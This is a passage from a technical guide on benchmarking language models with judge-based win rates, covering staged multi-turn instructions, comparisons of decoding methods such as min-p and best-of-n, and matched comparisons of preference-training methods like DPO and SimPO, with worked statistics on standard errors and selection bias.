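When instructions arrived in pieces, stronger models' scores fell by about the same proportion as weaker models' scores, and some close rankings changed. Averaged over the six tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-4.1 by 1.9 points with whole instructions and trailed it by about the same amount when they arrived in pieces.

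Results also varied more from run to run in staged conversations. Each model attempted each instruction ten times, and the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores more than doubled, while the 90th percentile score fell by only 16%. Setting the sampling temperature to zero still left a gap of about 30 points. A multi-turn benchmark that stores one reference conversation per task therefore compares every candidate with a single run whose quality depends partly on chance.

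### Replacing what the candidate wrote

Laban and colleagues' results suggest that a model's own replies contribute to the drop. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by editing finished conversations. They reused the staged tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 14B. Li, Li and colleagues are a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied preference leakage.

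Revealing the instructions in stages lowered the models' average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, by 13.7 points for Luna to 22.4 points for Qwen. For each staged conversation, Li and colleagues kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model rewrite the last reply. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering about a seventh of the average loss from staging the instructions.

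The average change is small because it combines large gains and large losses. Removing the earlier replies raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks that require calls to other software, but lowered them by 13.3 points on programming tasks, where those replies may contain useful code as well as mistakes. DeepSeek's score fell by 14.9 points overall, while the other four models' scores rose.

On the four task types scored as right or wrong, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. About 26% of the outcomes changed, but accuracy rose by only 5.6 percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out, as they did when the date in the prompt changed.

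Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the history, which might raise scores by itself. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated the word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the short replacements raised scores by 6.9 points and the length-matched ones by 6.8, so the shorter history doesn't seem to explain the gain. However, equal word counts don't guarantee equal token counts, and a long string of one repeated word is itself unusual text.

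Regenerating the last reply could also change the score by chance, so Li and colleagues tested for this in 40 conversations where Qwen had done worse than with the whole instruction. Replacing the history raised the score about 36 points more than regenerating the last reply with the history unchanged. The gain is this large partly because they selected conversations that had gone badly.

They then took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version, replaced one reply at a time, and had the model regenerate all later replies. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. With each conversation weighted equally, 31.5% of replacements helped, 10.8% hurt and 57.6% made no difference. How close a reply was to the end hardly predicted the effect of replacing it.

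Some of these gains would have occurred without any edit. In a control with the same 40 Qwen conversations, replacing a reply added an average of 8.5 points beyond the effect of regenerating the later replies. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 had an effect in the same direction in all three runs. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a particular reply caused a failure.

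These results are all task scores, and the recorded user messages stay the same even when a real user would have reacted differently to the edited replies. An evaluator could test win rates in a similar way by having the judge compare each candidate's last answer with the same reference answer twice, once after the candidate's own earlier replies and once after the reference generator's. If the candidates' ranking changed, it would depend on who wrote the earlier replies as well as on the quality of the last answers.

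## Comparing decoding methods with the same model

The same language model can produce different text under different decoding methods. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step. Plain sampling draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, which a temperature below 1 sharpens and a temperature above 1 flattens. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Best-of-n selection generates n complete answers and keeps one.

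An evaluator comparing decoding methods keeps the model's weights fixed, so it is natural to generate the reference answers with the same model and its ordinary decoding. This is usually plain or top-p sampling at the settings users would otherwise choose.

### An outside reference or a direct comparison

Suppose a team has a new sampler for a small open model and 805 AlpacaEval prompts. With an outside reference, the test has three steps:

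1. The model answers every prompt twice, once with ordinary decoding and once with the new sampler.
2. The judge compares all 1,610 answers with GPT-4 Turbo's stored answers.
3. The team subtracts one win rate from the other.

In a direct comparison, the first step is the same, but the judge then compares the two answers to each prompt with each other. That takes 805 comparisons, and a win rate above 50% favours the new sampler.

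If the new sampler is 0.4 logits stronger and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Comparisons | Expected win rates | Lead ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reference, midway between the two | 1,610 | 55.0% and 45.0% | 4.0 |
| Outside reference, 3 logits stronger | 1,610 | 5.7% and 3.9% | 1.7 |
| Direct | 805 | 59.9% | 5.7 |

The direct design detects the difference more reliably with half the judging, though a paired standard error would narrow the gap somewhat. It also avoids non-transitivity, because it measures the preference between the two methods instead of inferring it from two other preferences. But its result applies only to this model and doesn't show how either method compares with other systems. The outside reference helps with that by showing whether a gain is large or trivial relative to the distance to GPT-4 Turbo.

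Some studies compare each of several new decoding methods with ordinary decoding. The win rates are direct evidence of how each new method compares with ordinary decoding, but only indirect evidence of how the new methods compare with each other.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) instead compares every pair of settings. Its method, contrastive decoding, favours tokens that became more likely when the model went through preference training:

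score of a token = log(probability after training) − (1 − α) × log(probability before training)

At α = 1 the second term disappears, leaving ordinary decoding. With two 3-billion-parameter models, α values from 0 to 0.5 consistently beat those from 0.6 to 1, and answer lengths hardly changed. But contrastive decoding runs two models for every token, so these win rates don't show whether the extra computation could have improved results more if used another way.

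### What has to match

| What to match | How a mismatch affects the win rate |
|---|---|
| Rendered prompt | A different template, system prompt or date changes the probabilities before decoding begins. |
| History | With self-generated histories, the decoding method also changes the earlier replies. |
| Length limit | A low limit cuts off the method that rambles, and a high one lets the judge see the rambling. |
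| Stop rules | Truncation can discard the token that ends an answer, or make it more likely. |
| Compute per answer | A method that writes 16 drafts or runs a second model has more chances to do well. |
| Tuning effort | The best of many settings looks good partly by luck. |

Software matters too, because two programs can implement the same settings differently. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced the truncation method min-p and tested it with human raters twice. (This is not the Nguyen group that trained Llama-2-70B on back-and-forth translation.) Their first study used Hugging Face's library, which they say applied the temperature after truncation. Their second used vLLM, which applies it before. At temperature 2, plain sampling's quality rating fell from about 7.8 out of 10 in the first study to between 1.0 and 1.3 in the second.

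The order of the two steps can't explain that fall, because plain sampling doesn't truncate anything. The second study also used longer stories and told raters to penalize incoherence, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the software.

### Best-of-n needs a rival with the same budget

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a prompt and a selector keeps the one the judge likes most. The reference is a single answer from the same model. All 17 answers come from the same distribution, so the reference is the best of them only one time in 17. The selected answer wins 16/17 of the time, or 94%, although the model has not improved at all. In general, with a perfect selector and no ties:

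win rate of best-of-n against one sample = n / (n + 1)

Even best-of-2 would win 67%. These figures correctly show that extra sampling helps, but they don't separate the selector's skill from the advantage of having 16 answers to choose from. To test the selector, an evaluator should compare it with a simpler rule that chooses from the same number of answers, such as picking the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Picking at random would not be a suitable comparison, because it is no better than taking a single sample. AlpacaEval's leaderboard included no such comparison for the best-of-16 Snorkel model and ranked it beside models that wrote one answer per prompt.

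In practice the selector is often a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people or a judge will prefer. If it shares the judge's tastes, it will pick answers that please the judge more than they help a reader. Suppose a judge's score is half quality and half taste, in the sense that each contributes half the variance, and that both follow normal distributions. One reward model measures quality equally well but has unrelated tastes, while another scores answers exactly as the judge does. Each selects from 16 answers and faces a single sample:

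| Reward model | Win rate by quality alone | Win rate with this judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes unrelated to the judge's | about 83% | about 74% |
| Same tastes as the judge | about 83% | 94% |

The two selectors improve quality equally, but their scores from the judge differ by 20 points. Adding a second judge, with a different training history from the reward model, would show that much of this gap doesn't reflect quality. Matching the sampling budgets wouldn't help, because both selectors already choose from 16 answers.

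### One stored answer is one draw

When a model samples its answers, a second run gives different ones. A stored reference answer is therefore one draw from what the reference generator could have written, and it may be unusually good or bad. Four things make a win rate vary:

- **Prompts (P):** the candidate's chance of winning differs from prompt to prompt.
- **Candidate samples (C):** the candidate may write a good or a bad answer.
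- **Reference samples (R):** so may the reference generator.
- **The pairing (I):** the verdict depends on which two answers meet, and on any randomness in the judge.

If P, C, R and I are the corresponding variances, and the evaluator compares K candidate answers with each of L reference answers on N prompts, then:

variance of the win rate = (P + C/K + R/L + I/(K × L)) / N

More prompts reduce every term. More candidate answers leave P and R untouched, and only new reference answers reduce R.

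A model compared with itself gives a simple example. Its chance of winning is 50% on every prompt, so P is zero. If the judge is consistent and never declares a tie, the remaining variance of 1/4 splits equally, and C, R and I are each 1/12. On 805 prompts:

| Candidate answers per prompt | Reference answers per prompt | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.0 |
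| 10 | 10 | 0.5 |

With an outside reference, chance variation in the stored reference answers affects both decoding methods and partly cancels when the evaluator subtracts their win rates. It doesn't cancel in a direct comparison, so an unusually weak sample of answers from ordinary decoding makes the new method look better. The evaluator can measure this effect by running ordinary decoding again with a new random seed and comparing it with the first run. The win rate should be close to 50%, and its distance from 50% over several repeats shows how much sampling alone can change the result.

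### Sharing the random numbers

Evaluators can also sample both sides' responses using the same random numbers, a method called coupled generation. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. A sampler can choose a token by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and taking the token with the largest total, which picks every token with exactly its intended probability. In coupled generation, both models use the same random numbers at each step, which in practice means running them with the same seed.

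If two models give identical probabilities, they then choose the same token. Suppose one model gives "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 40%, while the other gives them 70% and 30%. Whenever the first picks "A", the second does too, because it gives "A" a higher probability. This changes which answers are paired together, but not how often each model writes each answer.

For an ordinary accuracy score, coupling leaves the average difference between two models unchanged and reduces its variance if the models tend to succeed and fail on the same draws. With coupling, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to measure the difference between very similar models with the same precision.

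Win rates behave differently. Take a prompt with one good and one bad answer, on which the weaker model gives the good one with probability p and the stronger with a higher probability q:

| | Independent sampling | Coupled sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model wins | p × (1 − q) | 0 |
| Stronger model wins | q × (1 − p) | q − p |

Coupling turns the weaker model's lucky wins, and an equal number of the stronger model's wins, into ties. Corvelo Benz and colleagues count only outright wins, so both models' win rates fall.

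The rankings can change as well. In their example, three models answer two prompts. The first model has a 40% chance of a good answer on one prompt and 100% on the other, the second has 48% and 90%, and the third has 50% and 89%. The last column below adds the score with ties counted as half, which is the same under both kinds of sampling.

| Model | Outright wins, independent | Outright wins, coupled | Ties as half, either way |
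|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.5% | 5.3% | 50.4% |
| Second | 15.7% | 2.3% | 49.6% |
| Third | 16.2% | 3.0% | 50.0% |

Coupling the sampling moves the first model from last place to first only if ties are ignored. If ties count as half a win, the model is first with or without coupling. On these two prompts, coupling therefore does not change the quantity that Arena-Hard's usual win rate measures.

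This holds only because each answer is either good or bad. With three levels of quality, coupling can change even a score that counts ties as half. Suppose two models each write poor, fair and excellent answers equally often. Under independent sampling, each scores 50%. If the shared random numbers paired poor with fair, fair with excellent and excellent with poor, one model would win two thirds of the time. The coupled win rate measures which model does better on the same random draws, but users of two separate systems get independent draws.

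In the experiment, six Llama models answered 500 real users' questions with ten seeds each, and GPT-4o judged every pair of models. Three of the six were compressed versions of the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Average win rate, independent | Average win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 38.6% | 36.7% |
| 8B, compressed to 8 bits | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| 8B, compressed to 4 bits (bnb) | 34.6% | 33.4% |
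| 8B, compressed to 4 bits (AWQ) | 33.1% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3B | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| Llama 1B | 16.6% | 16.5% |

The biggest falls were among the near-identical models, where coupling produced the most extra ties. The 8-bit model had 24% more ties with the original. The two tied for first place under independent sampling, but the original ranked first alone under coupled sampling. No two models swapped places, unlike in the example.

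Coupling seems well suited to comparing decoding methods, though Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared only models. Two methods on one model share a vocabulary, and at the same temperature they start from the same probabilities. With shared random numbers, a truncated and an untruncated sampler would write the same text until the untruncated one picked a token that truncation had removed. If that never happened, the evaluator could record a tie without calling the judge. After the first difference, the samplers have different contexts, so the shared random numbers gradually lose their effect.

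### The dispute over min-p

Min-p sampling discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's probability. If the most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%, a min-p setting of 0.1 puts the cutoff at 8% and leaves only the first. Top-p with p = 0.9 would keep the first three. When probability is spread more evenly and the top token has only 10%, the min-p cutoff drops to 1% and many tokens remain. In a paper selected for oral presentation at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Nguyen and colleagues argue that min-p allows higher temperatures, and so more varied writing, without a loss of coherence.

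Part of their evidence came from AlpacaEval's creative-writing test. The open model openchat-3.5-0106 wrote the answers, GPT-4 Turbo judged them, and the reference was the same model with plain sampling at temperature 1. The paper's later version lists the full results, including these:

| Temperature and method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, plain sampling (reference) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
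| Greedy decoding | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 1.0, top-p 0.90 | 50.1% | 52.6% |
| 1.0, top-p 0.98 | 50.4% | 53.0% |
| 0.8, top-p 0.98 | 51.3% | 54.7% |
| 1.0, min-p 0.05 | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| 1.0, min-p 0.10 | 50.1% | 53.2% |
| 1.5, min-p 0.05 | 48.6% | 48.1% |
| 1.5, min-p 0.10 | 56.5% | 58.1% |
| 1.5, min-p 0.10, another seed | 52.9% | 53.8% |
| 1.5, top-p 0.80 | 24.2% | 17.7% |

Most of these rest on about 700 comparisons, with a 95% margin of error of 3.7 points.

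Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed all the evidence for min-p and made four objections to the judge-based part. The version of the min-p paper that reviewers saw did not name the model or the judge and gave no margins of error. The comparison between min-p and top-p was indirect. Min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain sampling. At temperature 1, the paper reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.01% rather than 50.14%) but the lower of two for top-p (50.07% rather than 50.43%).

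The objection to the indirect design applies to comparing min-p with top-p. Their best scores at temperature 1 differ by 1.6 points, less than the two to three points by which non-transitivity and noise typically shift such predictions. But the reference answers came from ordinary sampling at temperature 1 from the same model, so each min-p score is a direct comparison with ordinary sampling, which non-transitivity does not weaken.

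Replacing 50.07% with 50.43% barely changes the comparison, so the selective reporting mattered little here. No raw win rate for min-p or top-p at temperature 1 is distinguishable from 50%. With length control, min-p 0.05 beats the reference at that temperature, with 55.1%, but top-p 0.98 scored almost as high at temperature 0.8. The main evidence for min-p is therefore at temperature 1.5, where its best setting had a raw win rate of 56.5% in one run and 52.9% in another. The paper's main table includes only the first run. The average, 54.7%, still suggests an advantage, but it comes from the best of many settings.

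The later version lists 16 settings that use min-p, nine that use top-p and two that use plain sampling at a fixed temperature. If all the settings were equally good and each score had an independent error of 1.9 points, the best of 16 would score about 3.3 points too high on average, the best of nine 2.8 and the best of two 1.1. Shared prompts and reference answers make the real bias smaller. Trying more settings for min-p could so explain a good part of its lead over plain sampling, but little of its lead over top-p.

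Min-p's tolerance of high temperatures looks better supported. At temperature 1.5, the best top-p setting won 24% of 95 comparisons, and three other top-p settings won at most 2%. However, the main table lists a 53.2% win rate for plain sampling at temperature 1.5, which is hard to trust. The full list has no entry for that setting, and top-p 0.98, which removes only the least likely 2% of the probability, won none of its 97 comparisons at the same temperature.

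### What equal tuning showed

Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a large test on grade-school mathematics problems. They tested nine models before and after instruction training, with 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six settings each for min-p, top-p and top-k, which samples from the k most likely tokens. They then drew equal numbers of settings at random for each sampler and recorded the best accuracy in each draw. This is also a best-of-n procedure, but it selects among settings rather than answers.

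With equal tuning, the samplers reached roughly the same accuracy. A second run with a different prompt format gave the same result, except that min-p did better with two Gemma 2 models.

The test shows that min-p helps little on such problems when users can tune the decoding settings. But the search included temperature 0, where every sampler becomes greedy decoding, and mathematical accuracy is usually best at low temperatures. The samplers' best results were therefore bound to be close, and the test could hardly have shown the advantage that Nguyen and colleagues claim for min-p at high temperatures. Accuracy on problems with one right answer is also a poor proxy for a judge's preferences among stories.

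Nguyen and colleagues responded mainly by revising their paper. They now name the model and the judge, give margins of error and report the higher top-p score. They argue that the common reference is consistent across evaluations, and that comparisons at fixed temperatures are closer to how people use samplers. They also added a side-by-side test in which GPT-4o scored stories written with min-p and top-p. Min-p scored higher on all five criteria, for example by 2.96 to 2.26 out of 10 for narrative flow. The critics wanted this direct comparison, but it used only three story prompts, and its averages include temperatures of up to 5, where both methods write badly.

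The dispute continued after the revision. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, a blog post with the same title as the critique, Schaeffer (2025) objects that the changes came after peer review and says the public comment acknowledging some of them was misleading and incomplete. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) adds that the paper's central claims have still not been revised and that conferences have repeatedly rejected the critique.

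The same post raises similar objections to a newer sampler. In *p-less Sampling*, Tan, Wu and Howard (2025) set the cutoff at the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, which leaves only the temperature to tune. They tested the method at temperatures from 0.5 to 2 and used length-controlled win rates for stories. Schaeffer points out that the main results compare it with other samplers that were each run at a single default setting. On the mathematics problems with Llama 2 7B, a tuned top-p scored 0.264, against 0.267 for p-less. In the human evaluation, p-less ran at temperature 2 and ordinary sampling at temperature 1, so the raters' preference could reflect either the sampler or the temperature.

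"Equal tuning" is harder to define when one method has no settings. That method can be compared with others at their default settings, which shows the gain for a user who never tunes, or with tuned versions, which shows the gain for a careful user. If a paper reports only the first comparison, a reader can't tell whether the new sampler produces better text or just has a better default. To find out, an evaluator can choose the other methods' settings on one set of prompts, then compare all the methods directly on another set, using several new answers from each.

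## Comparing training methods under matched conditions

Unlike decoding methods, training methods cannot be compared while keeping the model's weights fixed. Training can change how long a model's answers are and which temperature and chat template suit it. Two trained models may therefore rank differently under identical settings than when each uses its own best settings.

### Identical settings and tuned settings

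Take made-up win rates for models A and B, which two training methods produced from the same starting checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights):

| Temperature | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 42% |

A leads by 4 points if both run at temperature 0.5 and trails by 4 if both run at 0.9. If each runs at its better temperature, A leads by 2.

Identical settings show the effect of changing only the training method. They suit a team that wants to swap methods in an existing system without retuning it, or a researcher who wants to isolate a cause. Individually tuned settings show how well each method can do after the same amount of tuning, which matters more to someone who will tune whichever method they choose.

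Lu, Chan and colleagues (*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, 2024) had GPT-4 propose about 100 loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimize, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each. They kept all other training settings the same, taking them from an existing recipe for DPO. This isolates the effect of the loss function, but a good loss function that needed a different learning rate would have scored poorly.

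Some settings can't usefully be identical. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced a rival to DPO that also trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both methods give each answer a reward and push the preferred answer's reward above the rejected one's:

DPO reward = β × (log-probability under the model in training − log-probability under the frozen starting model)

SimPO reward = β × (log-probability under the model in training) / (number of tokens)

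DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, while SimPO averages them, so the same β means different things. In a later comparison using Llama 3 8B Instruct, β was 0.01 for DPO and 2.5 for SimPO. SimPO also has a margin, γ, by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the other's. (Meng and colleagues call SimPO "reference-free" because training doesn't need the frozen model. Its evaluation still uses reference answers.)

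### How the SimPO experiments set temperature and template

Meng and colleagues tuned each method's training separately but used the same decoding settings for all methods. They tried four learning rates for each method. For DPO they also tried three values of β, and for SimPO two values of β and six of γ. A full search would cover 12 combinations for DPO and 48 for SimPO.

| Starting model | Temperature on AlpacaEval 2 | How they chose it |
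|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.7 | Copied from Zephyr, an earlier chat model |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 0.5 | Copied from the Snorkel model |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.9 | Best of five values with DPO |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 0.9 | Same value as for the base model |

Every model used greedy decoding on Arena-Hard. The settings are therefore matched within each starting model, but differences between Mistral and Llama may partly reflect their different temperatures. The Llama temperature was chosen based on DPO's results, so any advantage from that choice should go to DPO and can't easily explain why SimPO did better. The experiments don't show how well SimPO would do at its own best temperature.

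If both methods' models were trained on text in the same chat template, the evaluator should use that template for both and check the final text that reaches each model. For example, an updated Llama 3 tokenizer occasionally puts two start-of-text tokens before a prompt when run with vLLM. SimPO's released Llama 3 models expect one, and the extra token can change their results. About a month after Princeton NLP first uploaded *Llama-3-Instruct-8B-SimPO*, a contributor proposed adding a chat template to the released files. People who used the files without one may have had to supply their own.

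The same model can score differently in two papers. Meng and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B Instruct before any further training. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) reports 22.92%. Since both teams used the same released model, the 3-point gap probably comes from the evaluation, including chance variation.

RainbowPO combines parts of several training methods and raises that score to 51.66%, which its developers call the best result of any open method on this starting model. But Meng and colleagues report 53.7% for SimPO in their best setup. We can't tell from these two numbers which method is better without rerunning both under matched conditions.

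### The AlphaPO table

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, ran such a comparison. Their method adds a parameter, α, that changes the shape of SimPO's reward, and with α at zero it is the same as SimPO. They took DPO's training settings and most decoding temperatures from the SimPO project. These are their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard (95% interval) |
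|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.18% | 36.84% | 34.1% (31.5–35.9) |
| SimPO | 42.05% | 36.90% | 32.8% (30.5–34.9) |
| AlphaPO | 45.37% | 40.97% | 34.6% (32.9–37.1) |

SimPO beats DPO by 2.9 points with length control, ties with it on the raw win rate and trails it by 1.3 points on Arena-Hard. Several explanations fit this pattern:

- **Length:** DPO's answers were 7% longer on AlpacaEval and 11% longer on Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval's correction makes up for this, but these Arena-Hard scores have no correction.
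- **Decoding:** the models sampled at temperature 0.9 on AlpacaEval and used greedy decoding on Arena-Hard. SimPO may suit sampling better.
- **Prompts:** most Arena-Hard prompts are technical, and DPO may be better at those.
- **Reference:** the stored answers come from GPT-4 Turbo in one benchmark and GPT-4-0314 in the other.
- **Chance:** the Arena-Hard intervals overlap widely.

Running Arena-Hard at temperature 0.9 and adding its style correction would test the first two explanations. Until someone runs these tests, the claim that SimPO beats DPO holds for only one column.

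The SimPO paper has results for the same comparison. Both teams also trained on two sets of preferences. For each training prompt, the starting model wrote five answers, and a reward model (PairRM or ArmoRM) picked the best and the worst. The table gives SimPO's lead over DPO in points:

| Experiment | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, PairRM | +4.4 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
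| Gupta and colleagues, PairRM | +2.9 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| Meng and colleagues, ArmoRM | +5.5 | 0.0 | +1.3 |
| Gupta and colleagues, ArmoRM | +4.5 | +0.9 | −0.1 |

SimPO has a length-controlled lead in all four experiments, so that result looks fairly solid for this starting model. The other two columns show no consistent advantage. DPO's answers on AlpacaEval were longer every time, so SimPO's advantage depends heavily on whether the length correction removes a bias or penalizes useful detail. All four rows also use the same AlpacaEval prompts, so the lead could be specific to them.

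### The paired standard error

The gap between two methods' win rates has a smaller error when the methods tend to win and lose on the same prompts. The formula for the gap's standard error can include that correlation:

standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

SE_A and SE_B are the two win rates' standard errors, and ρ is the correlation between the methods' verdicts across prompts. If ρ is zero, the formula reduces to the usual one for independent results. A simpler way to get the same answer is to subtract one method's verdict from the other's on each prompt, then divide the standard deviation of these differences by √N. This also works with ties and AlpacaEval 2's fractional verdicts.

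Suppose method A wins 40% of the time and method B 43% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with plain wins and losses and a correlation of 0.5. The numbers of prompts would be about:

| | B beats the reference | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| A beats the reference | 236 | 86 |
| A loses | 110 | 373 |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Treating the results as independent gives the gap a standard error of 2.5 points, while the paired formula gives 1.7:

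√(1.73² + 1.74² − 2 × 0.5 × 1.73 × 1.74) ≈ 1.7

The 95% interval for B's 3-point lead narrows from [−1.8, 7.8] to [−0.4, 6.4], but the lead is still not statistically significant. The evaluator would need about 2,100 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of this size.

Readers can't work out ρ from two published win rates, so papers should include the verdict on every prompt or at least a table like the one above. Meng et al. and Gupta et al. both plot such joint results for some of their models, but neither paper gives a paired standard error.

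On Arena-Hard, the confidence intervals for DPO and SimPO imply standard errors of about 1.1 points each. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the gap of 1.3 points is only 1.2 times its standard error. The correlation would have to be above 0.8 for the gap to be significant.

SimPO's length-controlled lead of 2.9 points is less certain. Gupta and colleagues put the standard error of the raw win rate at 1.4 points for each method. If the length-controlled win rates have about the same error, the lead is about two standard errors when the correlation between the two methods' results is 0.5, and 1.4 standard errors when there is no correlation. To get a proper interval, an evaluator can draw 805 prompts at random with replacement, keep both methods' results on each prompt together, refit both length corrections and record the gap. Repeating this about a thousand times shows how much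 the gap varies.

None of these errors includes the variation between training runs. SimPO's raw win rate with PairRM was 40.5% in Meng and colleagues' experiment and 36.9% in Gupta and colleagues', with nearly the same training settings. This 3.6-point difference is larger than SimPO's raw lead over DPO in any of the four experiments. Some of it may come from sampling new answers, but a single run of each method is weak evidence for choosing between them.

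### Choosing the best checkpoint on the benchmark

A 95% interval assumes that the evaluator chose the model without looking at the results on the test prompts. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent. Each has a 2.5% chance of scoring so well that its whole interval lies above its true win rate. The chance that the best of the ten does so is:

1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22%

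As with the min-p settings, the best score overestimates the true win rate on average. With 805 prompts and a true win rate of 40%, the overestimate is up to 2.6 points, and the published interval does not account for it.

If both methods get the same number of tries, much of the bias cancels when the evaluator subtracts their scores. If all settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of 48 SimPO settings would score about 1 point higher than the best of 12 DPO settings. That difference could matter for a close result but would not explain SimPO's 4.4-point lead in the first experiment.

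Gupta and colleagues write that SimPO's settings are tuned on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 and that the win rate determines which model to keep. They also measured the length-controlled win rate at several values of α, and their main results use the values that scored best, such as 0.25 for Llama 3. AlphaPO's 45.37% is therefore partly a result of selection. On Arena-Hard, which they don't name as a basis for selection, AlphaPO leads DPO by 0.5 points, compared with 6.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

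Separate prompts for the choice and the final test avoid this problem, and an experiment by Lu and colleagues shows why they matter. They picked seven of their loss functions by MT-Bench score, and all seven scored slightly higher there than DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, only three had a higher raw win rate than DPO. The loss function with the best MT-Bench score won 10.7% against GPT-4, compared with DPO's 11.2%. The difference between the benchmarks may explain some of this, but luck probably played a large part, because MT-Bench has only 80 questions and the leads were less than 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

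### Which models to compare

Don-Yehiya and colleagues turn their experiments on reference generators into a decision procedure:

1. **A new method with a close predecessor:** compare the two directly.
2. **Up to three models with no obvious reference:** compare every pair.
3. **Four or more models, but no need for a full ranking:** compare only the pairs that matter to the study, and report a win rate for each. A paper might compare its new method with a standard one, and an enhanced version with the new method.
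4. **A full ranking of four or more models:** use an outside reference of middling strength, check its informativeness on a small sample, and publish that figure with the results.

In the first case, they recommend using the new model as the reference. The choice matters only when there is more than one older method. Using the new model as the common opponent compares it directly with every older method, while using the closest older method compares the new model directly with that method alone.

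Comparing a new method with four older ones on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts takes four pairings, or 3,220 comparisons, if the new model's answers are the reference. It takes 4,025 comparisons with an outside reference and 8,050 if every pair of models is compared.

For each starting model, Gupta and colleagues made 2,415 comparisons between the answers from three training methods and GPT-4 Turbo's. With the same number, they could have compared all three pairs of methods directly. They would have lost the link to the public leaderboard, but readers would know how often a judge prefers SimPO's answers to DPO's.

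### The starting checkpoint as the reference

The model from which both methods started is another natural opponent. A win rate of 50% against it means that the judge sees no overall improvement from training. Lu and colleagues scored the same trained models against both GPT-4 and their starting checkpoint:

| Loss function | Raw, against GPT-4 | Raw, against the checkpoint | Length-controlled, against GPT-4 | Length-controlled, against the checkpoint |
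|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.2% | 78.7% | 12.8% | 63.3% |
| PADLL | 14.1% | 81.1% | 14.9% | 64.1% |
| AQFL | 13.6% | 79.3% | 15.6% | 64.4% |
| DiscoPOP | 13.2% | 79.3% | 14.8% | 65.2% |
| PFL | 8.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% | 56.1% |

Comparing against the starting checkpoint instead of GPT-4 made it much easier to see that PFL was worse than DPO. The raw gap was 10.5 points (5.5 unpaired standard errors) against the checkpoint and 3.1 points (2.4 standard errors) against GPT-4. Using the checkpoint did not help to separate the better methods. PADLL's raw lead over DPO was 2.4 points against the checkpoint and 2.8 against GPT-4.

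Lu and colleagues conclude that the top three differ significantly in only one column, where DiscoPOP leads with 65.2% against the checkpoint. Their standard errors of about 0.3 points leave out sampling error. The raw win rates in the same experiment have standard errors of about 1.2 points, so DiscoPOP's lead of 0.8 points could easily be chance.

The length correction also cuts DPO's win rate against the checkpoint from 78.7% to 63.3%, which means much of the apparent improvement was associated with longer answers. If training makes nearly every answer longer than the checkpoint's, even the corrected score relies on extrapolation.

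A model can also achieve a high win rate against its starting checkpoint while getting worse at other skills. In Meng and colleagues' first experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 26.0% to 40.3% with DPO and 44.7% with SimPO. Accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO and 50.7% with SimPO. Meng and colleagues suggest several causes, including the training data and a mismatch between chat templates. Evaluators should therefore also run the starting checkpoint and the trained models on a few tests with known answers.

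### A protocol for two training methods

Suppose a team wants to know whether its new method beats DPO on single-turn requests when both are tuned equally. The team trains Llama 3 8B Instruct with each method on the same data.

1. The team reserves AlpacaEval's 805 prompts for the final test and collects 300 other prompts for making choices.
2. It trains 12 versions with each method and keeps only the weights from the end of each run. It picks the best version of each on the 300 prompts.
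3. It tries the same five temperatures for each method on those prompts and picks the best for each. It also chooses a shared temperature before the final test.
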